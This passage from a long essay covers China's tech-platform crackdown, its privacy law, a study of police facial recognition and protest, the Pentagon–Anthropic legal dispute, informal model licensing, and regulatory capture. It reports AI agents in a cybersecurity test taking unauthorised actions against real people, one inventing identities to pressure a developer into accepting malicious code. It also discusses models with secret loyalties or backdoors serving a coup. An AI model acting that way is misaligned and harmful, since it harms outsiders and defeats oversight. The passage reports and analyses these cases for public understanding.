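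Didi's fine was more than 4% of its annual revenue, close to the 5% maximum under the personal information law, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022). Its chief executive and president also had to pay 1 million yuan (about $148,000) each. Didi had already left the New York Stock Exchange when it was fined.

### A softer approach, then new cases

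In July 2023 regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million) and also penalised Tencent, the owner of WeChat. Investors took this as good news. *Ant Group gets ‘very manageable’ $984 million fine* (Chen and Liu, 2023) described the fines as a signal that the crackdown was over. Regulators said they would move to "normalised supervision", according to Central Banking's *Chinese regulators impose fines on Ant Group and Tenpay*. The government needed private companies to invest and hire again, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada linked the change in policy to a weak recovery from the pandemic, rising youth unemployment and tensions with the United States.

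The Chinese government now needs its technology companies for AI too. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged financial firms to invest early and for the long term in "hard technology". State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to figures cited in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026).

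The biggest AI companies depend on the state less than that figure implies. Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing* projects that 13 leading firms will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. They raise much of their money from shareholders and bank loans, and Rhodium expects state-led investment to stay focused on chips. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu also rely on money from online shopping and advertising, so their AI plans depend partly on household spending.

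China has continued to enforce competition law while supporting AI. In July 2026 the regulator penalised the travel company Trip.com for making some hotels deal only with it and give it the lowest price online. In September regulators opened investigations into units of Meituan and Alibaba. The Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026) connects these cases with the government's struggle to raise consumer spending.

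| Company and date | Main offence | Payment to the state | Direct benefit to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 2021 | Stopping merchants from using competing sites | 18.228 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) | Merchants can sell elsewhere |
| Meituan, October 2021 | Stopping restaurants from using competing apps | 3.442 billion yuan ($530 million) | 1.289 billion yuan of deposits returned to merchants |
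| Didi, July 2022 | Unlawful collection and handling of data | 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) | No compensation for passengers or drivers |
| Trip.com, July 2026 | Exclusive deals and control of hotel prices | 5.179 billion yuan ($760 million) | 122 million yuan returned to hotels |

Most of the money went to the state. Meituan's refund went to 1.6 million merchants, according to Jiemian's *Meituan fined US$530 million for antitrust violations*. That is an average of about 800 yuan ($125) each. Trip.com had to pay the state 42 times as much as it had to return to hotels. The state's share included 1.658 billion yuan that the company had gained illegally, partly at the hotels' expense. Hotels can still sue for their losses, though a small guesthouse may decide a lawsuit is not worth the cost.

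The end of exclusive contracts probably mattered more to merchants than the refunds. A restaurant that can join a second delivery app can threaten to move its business there if Meituan raises its commission. But Trip.com was still using exclusive contracts almost five years after the Alibaba decision. Guesthouse owners in Yunnan province said their commissions had risen from 8–10% to 12–18%, according to Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026). They often lost money on the platforms but couldn't leave without losing their customers.

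### New rights for users and couriers

The most useful legal change for individuals was the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021. Under the law, translated in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), people can withdraw their consent to a company's use of their data, and the company cannot then refuse to serve them unless it needs the data to provide the service. They can also ask for a copy of their data or have it sent to another company.

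Chinese law requires a company that uses automated systems to recommend products or content to offer a version that ignores the user's personal characteristics, or to give the user an easy way to refuse. When an automated decision greatly affects someone, that person can demand an explanation and refuse to let a computer decide alone, a right that could have helped the victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme. The law also forbids unreasonable price differences between customers.

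Separate rules on algorithms, in force since March 2022, require platforms to let people switch off personalised recommendations. They also require companies that manage workers by algorithm to protect those workers' pay and rest. Under guidance issued in July 2021, couriers should earn at least the local minimum wage, and platforms should not set delivery times by the strictest possible calculation. The Meituan decision also required the company to protect couriers' rights and report to the regulator for three years.

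It is unclear how many people switch recommendations off. In November 2024 the government began a campaign to make platforms comply with the algorithm rules, including those on the off switch and delivery times, which suggests that many had not been complying fully. Meituan later said it would phase out deductions from couriers' pay for late deliveries by the end of 2025. Official pressure can therefore improve working conditions, but Meituan made this promise more than three years after the first guidance.

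When the privacy law passed, the legal scholar Zhang (2021) warned that it might protect users less than many expected and could strengthen the dominant companies. Compliance costs are one reason it could strengthen them, since a start-up cannot afford a legal department as large as Alibaba's.

Some measures from the same period reduced people's choices. In 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and limited children to one hour of online gaming a day, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Many parents may have welcomed these rules, but those who disagreed could not decide for their own children.

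### A zoo and a city government

People can enforce some of these rights against companies. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had begun to require face scans from annual pass holders. The courts ordered the park to delete his facial and fingerprint data and pay him 1,038 yuan (about $160). The privacy law has since made such cases easier to win, because a company that harms someone by misusing their data has to pay unless it proves it was not at fault.

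The privacy law also applies to government bodies, but much less strictly. They do not need consent to use data for their legal duties, and they do not have to tell people about it if doing so would interfere with those duties. Cameras in public places may identify people when necessary for "public security", a purpose the police can easily claim.

The legal scholar Rogier Creemers concludes in *China's emerging data protection framework* (2022) that China's data protection law mainly governs relations between large technology companies and consumers, and does not meaningfully limit the state's use of data. EU Cyber Direct's *Data protection in China* likewise finds that the law leaves government bodies wide discretion.

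Mondaq's *China's GDPR is Coming* describes a draft data protection law under which a government body that breaks the rules mainly faces correction by a higher authority and discipline for the officials responsible. The final law kept this arrangement. Citizens can sue government agencies over some decisions under a different law, but the Communist Party controls the courts, so these suits are a weak check on anything its leaders care about.

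In June 2022, people who had lost access to their savings at several rural banks planned to protest in the city of Zhengzhou. City officials misused the pandemic tracking system to turn more than 1,300 depositors' health codes red, which barred them from travelling or entering public buildings. After a national outcry, the city's disciplinary body punished five officials. Publicity and superior officials corrected this abuse, but the depositors had no independent body that could order the city to stop.

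### Facial recognition and protest

The government punished Didi for collecting faces, but state agencies have sought large collections of their own. In 2018 a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) searched almost 3 million government purchases from 2013 to 2019, including this one, for facial recognition technology. They wanted to know whether such systems helped the government prevent protests, and whether the government's orders helped AI companies.

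The study compared police purchases of facial recognition with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. When a prefecture, an area about the size of a large city and its surroundings, had more unrest than usual, its police bought more facial recognition in the next three months. The effect was moderate. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation, a common measure of variation, raised purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations.

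Unrest and purchases might both have risen for another reason, such as a change in the local economy. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local weather affects whether people in a prefecture protest too, but it has no obvious connection with police budgets. Unrest predicted from the weather also led to more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger.

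They also used the weather to test whether the technology worked, by checking whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect by about a quarter, so weather that would normally lead to eight extra incidents would lead to about six. The effect fell by half or more where police had bought large amounts of both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not reduce the effect, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools, so a generally modern local government is an unlikely explanation.

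Police departments also hired fewer people a year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. This is early evidence for the fear that AI will let rulers manage with fewer loyal people.

The companies benefited too. Two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with high unrest, an AI company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and many were for commercial customers. These companies also became more likely to export than companies whose first contract in a similar place was with another part of government. Beraja and colleagues suggest that police contracts provide money and data that companies can use to develop other products. The government can therefore depend on AI companies in one field while restraining them in another.

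The estimated effect on unrest is only weakly significant in some versions of the analysis. The police chose where to buy AI, so places with more of it may have differed in ways the tests missed. Censorship could distort the news reports, although Beraja and colleagues argue that censors usually leave local unrest alone and that their results are similar for more and less sensitive events. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and they could not tell whether the growth in facial recognition drew money and talent from other kinds of AI.

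The data also end before November 2022, when people in several heavily monitored cities protested against pandemic restrictions. The government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks, probably in part because of the protests. Protest was still possible and could still have an effect, but surveillance had made it riskier, and police later traced and detained some of those who took part.

### Consumer protection or the removal of a rival?

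The government says it began the campaign because platforms had exploited merchants, consumers and workers, and much of the evidence supports this. Exclusive contracts harmed merchants, Didi collected data it had no right to, and the Trip.com investigation followed complaints about unfair terms. Trip.com had not challenged the government politically, so fear of a rival does not easily explain its punishment. The privacy law also gives people rights that the government would not have needed to include if it only wanted to humble billionaires.

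Alternatively, the Party may have acted because technology companies had become too powerful for its comfort. The legal scholars Lu and Zhang (2021) describe growing official concern about the companies' economic power and influence. Regulators stopped Ant's share sale just after Ma's criticism and began investigating Didi just after its listing.

The history of the privacy law supports the same conclusion. According to The China Project's *China's data legislation matures* (2022), scholars had called for such a law since at least the mid-2000s, when government bodies and state-owned enterprises held most personal data and had little interest in legal limits on themselves. The law passed after private companies had also gathered enormous amounts of data.

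Both motives were probably present, and a government can protect consumers partly because it needs them. China's leaders want households to spend more, so they have a reason to care whether platforms cheat people. This implicit alignment is unreliable, since the government also needs investment and jobs, which led it to ease the pressure on platforms in 2023.

Citizens are not always worse off when the state loses a corporate rival. Alibaba and Didi pursued their own interests, and there is little reason to think they would have defended people against the police. Still, wealthy companies can fund newspapers, hire lawyers and resist official demands for data, and what happened to Jack Ma gives them strong reasons not to.

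### Who holds the new power

The campaign made the companies more obedient to the government, but that does not by itself make them more answerable to their users or workers. Nor did the campaign permanently shrink the companies: Alibaba's revenue passed 1 trillion yuan for the first time in the year to March 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba and Tech Peers Pivot Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

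Some of the changes did give people power of their own. A restaurant can leave Meituan for a competitor, and a user can refuse targeted recommendations, without asking an official first. Couriers' protections are less secure. If Meituan ignores the rules on pay and delivery times, couriers can complain or sue individually, but they cannot form an independent union because China permits only unions that belong to a Party-controlled federation.

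Some had tried to organise anyway. Chen Guojiang, a courier in Beijing, ran online chat groups where thousands of other couriers shared advice and complaints about the platforms. The groups were an early, small form of the countervailing power that Galbraith wanted governments to encourage. Police detained Chen in February 2021 and held him for most of the year. He was still in custody that October, when the regulator ordered Meituan to protect couriers' rights.

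## The US government's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could choose a target and fire without human approval. The government responded by labelling the company a risk to national security. American companies can challenge their government in court, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March 2026. Because a private firm claimed to be protecting citizens from the state, the dispute raises the question of whether an elected government or a company should set limits on powerful AI.

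### From a contract to a blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. By January 2026 the company's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always ruled out the two disputed uses. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while those limits were in force.

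In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction before Claude could join a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

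Pete Hegseth, the Trump administration's secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He also raised the possibility of declaring the company essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and forcing it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

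The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would have stopped a firm that made army boots from using Claude to write its advertisements.

Afterwards, on 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote a four-page memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said they were "very close here".

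Within a week, agencies including the State Department, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs moved to stop using Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of them.

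Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other label. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges gave less weight to one company's financial losses than to the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

### Two laws and two rulings

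| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Section 3252, on sensitive military systems | Section 4713, from a 2018 law on technology bought by federal agencies |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
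| When the company should have had a hearing | Before the government acted | Afterwards was soon enough |
| Result | Label, government-wide ban and contractor boycott unlawful | Label stands |

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly.

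Lin found the government's own statements decisive. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was being hostile "through the press". The two limits had existed for two years without anyone calling them dangerous. The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company, which weakened the claim that its refusal was the real reason.

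She also ruled that the company did not fit the definition in section 3252, which concerns covert sabotage. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and once the Pentagon had installed a Claude model, the company could not change it, shut it down or see what users typed. The law also required Hegseth to explain why milder measures would fail, and he had not done so. His lawyers conceded that he had no legal authority for the boycott by military contractors.

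In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the broader wording of the 2018 law, under which a supplier is a risk if it might "manipulate" how a product is designed or works and so stop an agency from using it. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The judges accepted that the company meant well but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports.

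Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not reassure Katsas, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and the company could shape each one in training. Lin had given more weight to the tests that the Pentagon and cloud companies run before they approve a model. Testing is a good way to find ordinary refusals, but a model may still behave unexpectedly in a situation that nobody tested.

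The evidence of past refusals was thin. In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

Much of the disagreement between the courts comes from the different wording of the two laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. But the judges also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it was punishing criticism, while Katsas and Rao concluded that it was responding to a refusal to sign. That difference matters beyond this dispute because the government may not punish a company for its opinions but has wide freedom to choose its suppliers.

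Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and thought it required deception, which would exclude a supplier that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* notes that Trump appointed both judges in the majority. President Joe Biden appointed Lin, but party does not fully explain the judges' disagreement, since Henderson is also a Republican appointee.

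The rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it for other customers. The Justice Department had described a narrower restriction than the one Hegseth announced in his post. It told the courts that under the section 3252 label a contractor could even use Claude as a tool for writing military software, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

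Both cases may continue for years. The government plans to appeal Lin's decision (Stanciuc, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

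### Control over what companies release

The label affected what the government and its contractors could buy, but the government also restricted what Anthropic could offer everyone else. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July.

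An executive order Trump issued the same month called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, but OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that a licensing system now exists in practice. A company that has seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market has a strong reason to ask permission first, even though the order doesn't require it.

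There are good reasons to test powerful models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) reports in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software developer into accepting malicious code.

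An informal system protects companies and the public less than an openly enacted one could. A licensing law would normally state which tests a model must pass, how long officials may take and where a company can appeal. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check whether the administration treated a critic's models more harshly than a supporter's.

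Ordinary users had no say in the June decision either. Someone whose personal AI representative ran on a withdrawn model would have lost it for 19 days, or had to switch to another, because of a dispute between the model's maker and the government. This would be most dangerous for someone who was using it to challenge the government.

### The case for leaving the decision to the government

American voters can remove a president who uses AI badly, but not Dario Amodei. Katsas accepted that AI in warfare carries serious risks, but wrote that in a republic the president and the secretary of war must decide "how best to balance the competing risks", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same argument in April, saying that military authority did not belong to a technology company,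 according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026).

The government did not claim that companies must work for it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, supported the Pentagon but accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to a supplier taking on essential military work and then keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

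Soldiers also need software that works when they expect it to. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court took seriously the possibility that an overly restricted model would stop during an operation and cause the operation to fail. The Pentagon's concern grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Michael also said that the company had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to its limits, which would be hard to accept during a battle.

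Other suppliers could demand the same power and use it for purposes that Anthropic's admirers would dislike. A satellite company might refuse to carry signals for the defence of an ally, or a software company might forbid an agency to use its products to enforce environmental law. If voters had elected a government that promised to do these things, the supplier would be overruling those voters.

The phrase "all lawful uses" leaves Congress and the courts to set the limits. On this view, anyone who thinks the law permits too much should ask legislators to change it. The Pentagon has also said that it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

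That answer is less satisfactory while the law is out of date. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, told the D.C. Circuit that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States from AI surveillance. For example, American agencies have bought people's location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. A team of analysts could use such records to follow only a few people, but AI could combine the records with purchases and social media posts to profile almost anyone. A promise to act lawfully might not prevent this.

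The democratic argument also justifies changing suppliers much better than it justifies punishing one. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI company it liked, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The government replied that dropping Anthropic as a direct supplier would leave Claude inside other contractors' products. That might justify excluding Claude from military systems, but not telling a boot manufacturer to stop using it for advertisements.

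Voters need to know what officials are doing to hold them to account. Few people would have heard of a clause in a contract for classified systems if Anthropic had signed it. Its refusal and the public argument that followed gave voters a chance to form an opinion.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, one of its two limits, bears on an older restraint on governments. A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and some may refuse. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers and police officers were slow to enforce it. The legislature was able to end martial law within hours, which the country's Constitutional Court later credited partly to these soldiers and police and to citizens who protested.

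Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this restraint, even in established democracies. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. A president with an obedient army of drones would not need to persuade generals or troops to cooperate.

An AI company's executives could also threaten democracy by giving their models secret loyalties. A military robot might pass every security test and later take orders from the person who arranged its training. Michael raised a related fear in his memorandum when he warned of hidden biases and backdoors in Claude, though the government produced no evidence of any. A small group inside a company or a government might also keep the most capable AI for itself and use its advantage in hacking, weapons design and political strategy to gain power.

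Davidson and colleagues want companies and governments to agree on rules that stop AI systems from helping with a coup, and to build those rules into the systems. They want auditors to check the systems for secret loyalties. They say companies should share their strongest capabilities with several institutions, so that no small group has exclusive access, and governments should buy AI for critical work from more than one independent supplier. They also call for clear principles on how governments may use advanced AI and for closer oversight of the companies that develop it.

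The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could make the first of these safeguards risky for a supplier. Suppose a company trained its models to refuse to help arrest opposition politicians without a warrant. It would have changed its product's design to deny the government a function, and under the ruling its good intentions would be irrelevant. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the model was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. The company would be much safer if a statute required the refusal.

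Human refusal is an unreliable protection. Soldiers have carried out many coups and massacres, and an AI system that consistently obeyed the law might restrain a leader better than a frightened conscript would. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to behave that way, so this objection supports their proposals more than it undermines their warning. A more serious difficulty is that someone must decide what the law requires. If a president and a legislature each claimed to be acting lawfully, whoever wrote the model's rules could end up choosing between them. If that were a company, the government's complaint about unelected executives would be much stronger than it was in 2026.

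Another safeguard, giving more institutions access to powerful AI, makes it harder for one group to dominate but gives more people an opportunity to misuse it. Having several suppliers provides little protection if they all accept the same terms, and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon AI contract.

No country can yet run an army or a government without people, so a coup of this kind is not imminent. But the need for people's cooperation could become a weaker restraint well before that changes. A leader who needs 500 people to cooperate has fewer people who might refuse than one who needs 50,000, and can choose them more carefully. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments had begun to hire fewer people a year after buying facial recognition.

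### Did Anthropic's refusal protect citizens?

There is no public evidence that Anthropic's refusal prevented a particular act of surveillance or an autonomous attack. Even when the limits were in force, they were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the terms by technical means, so Americans were relying on the Pentagon to keep its word. The surveillance limit also protected only Americans.

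The Pentagon could also turn to other companies. Hegseth told Amodei that no other supplier had raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said its agreement included safeguards, but Amodei called them "safety theater" in a message to his staff. He was criticising a competitor that had just won the work, so his opinion is not independent evidence about the safeguards.

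AI companies face a collective action problem. All of them might prefer a world in which no supplier helps with mass surveillance, but a company that drops its limits can win the contracts of those that keep them. The government's response added to the disadvantage of refusing. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what might count as a supply chain risk. Anthropic's petition makes a similar point about companies that refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA and Anthropic have an interest in the outcome, but Henderson, who does not, shared the concern.

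The refusal did have some value. It made the Pentagon's position public, and the lawsuit forced the government to disclose emails and a memorandum that citizens would not otherwise have seen. If Lin's ruling survives on appeal, it will also make it harder for the government to punish other critics. The dispute encouraged some employees of Anthropic's competitors, OpenAI and Google, to support it in court. In Galbraith's terms, a wealthy company acted as a countervailing power against the state.

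But citizens would be unwise to depend on such a company. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions during the negotiations and could abandon the last two whenever its executives changed their minds. The government had threatened it with the loss of billions of dollars while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company with less money or less determined leaders might have given in. If it had, no citizen could have sued to make it keep its limits, just as Pettit's slave has no way to make a kindly master stay kind.

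Joani Reisen had a legal right to an external review, and her insurer could not withdraw it. Anthropic's contract gave Americans no comparable protection. Congress could protect them better by writing the two limits into law for every agency and supplier, and by letting people who suspect unlawful surveillance take their case to an independent judge. An elected body would then have set the limits, which would meet the government's main objection, and the limits would no longer depend on one company's principles.

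### Proposals for public control

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, goes further and proposes that the government take over the two companies if investors conclude they cannot make enough money. Schneier and Sanders doubt the business is sustainable, because a model is expensive to train but a newer one replaces it within months, and because Chinese and open competitors give away models that are nearly as good. Neither company has failed, and they admit they do not know when one might.

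Schneier and Sanders's plan would divide each company in two. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. The data centres would become regulated utilities like those that supply water and electricity, often with local or regional owners. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and salaries would match those of the civil service. Schneier and Sanders expect public models to be more transparent, free of advertising, and designed to be useful rather than to replace human workers.

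Those would be real benefits, but nationalisation could remove the independence that let Anthropic refuse. The directors of the national laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons do not decide how the president may use those weapons. Congress could protect a public AI laboratory by giving its leaders fixed terms and writing limits on surveillance into its founding law. Without such protection, a president who wanted AI for surveillance could order the laboratory to provide it.

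In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes every form of public ownership of AI companies. He rejects both Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50% public stake in large AI companies and the share or profit arrangements that Trump administration officials have reportedly discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic. Thierer argues that competition between companies reveals which ideas work, but that if the government owned part of the industry, officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He also fears that public ownership would threaten free speech. He would address AI's harms through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

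The Anthropic dispute supports part of his case. A government that tried to ruin a company over a contract might do more damage if it owned the company. A public stake would also give officials a financial interest in the companies they were supposed to regulate. But the dispute also shows that private ownership offers limited protection. The government owned no shares in Anthropic when it banned federal agencies from using Claude or when it made the company withdraw its models.

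Switzerland has tried a smaller version of public AI. Its universities, research funders and supercomputing centre built a model called Apertus, first released in September 2025, without taking over any company. According to Schneier and Sanders, these institutions trained it on properly licensed data, using existing public computers and hydroelectric power. Anyone can download Apertus and run it on their own equipment, which suits a personal AI representative because no supplier or government can easily take the copy back. But Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it came out, so although its users would be more independent than Claude's, they would probably have the weaker AI in a dispute with a government or a large firm.

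## AI companies' influence on American AI law

While the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to change its terms, Anthropic and its competitors were spending money to influence American law. AI companies, their leaders and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues warn of a cycle in which companies use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and the resulting policies make them wealthier. A state that people had strengthened for their own protection could then end up protecting the companies. The fights over American law that AI companies won and lost between 2024 and 2026 are evidence of how far such a cycle has gone.

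### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler, who had criticised Galbraith's theory of countervailing power, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mostly for its benefit rather than to protect the public. The article came to define the idea of regulatory capture, although it never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

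Stigler starts from the state's power to compel people, which companies lack. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. He expected most industries to prefer protection from competitors over cash, because newcomers would soon claim a share of any subsidy. American oil refiners, for example, benefited from import limits that cost the public at least $5 billion a year, though he estimated that they would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive.

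His main example is trucking. In the early 1930s railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the country, states set looser weight limits where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

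An industry can win such favours in a democracy because it gains a lot from one rule, while each voter loses a little and has hundreds of other issues to follow. Stigler thought voters would have rejected the oil limits in a direct and informed vote, but such votes are rare.

### How to tell capture from lobbying

Stigler recommended inferring a regulation's real purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider this far too loose, because almost any rule leaves somebody better off. Scholars have also repeatedly cited an 1892 letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission supervising them. In it, the lawyer Richard Olney told a railway president that the commission would come to share the railways' view, but the letter shows only what one lawyer expected.

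Carpenter and Moss say that anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Lobbying alone satisfies only part of the third requirement. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real capture because companies seldom write down their intentions, but they think false accusations of capture are currently more common.

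They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the regulation. Under weak capture, the industry has made the regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Stigler's followers often conclude that a captured regulation should be abolished, which makes sense only if the capture is strong.

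One account of the public interest in AI is that people are safer when someone independent of a developer checks its safety claims. That could be wrong, for example if auditors missed the serious dangers and only added costs. Another possible measure of the public interest, which Carpenter and Moss mention, is what voters or their representatives repeatedly decide.

### Do politicians ignore ordinary people?

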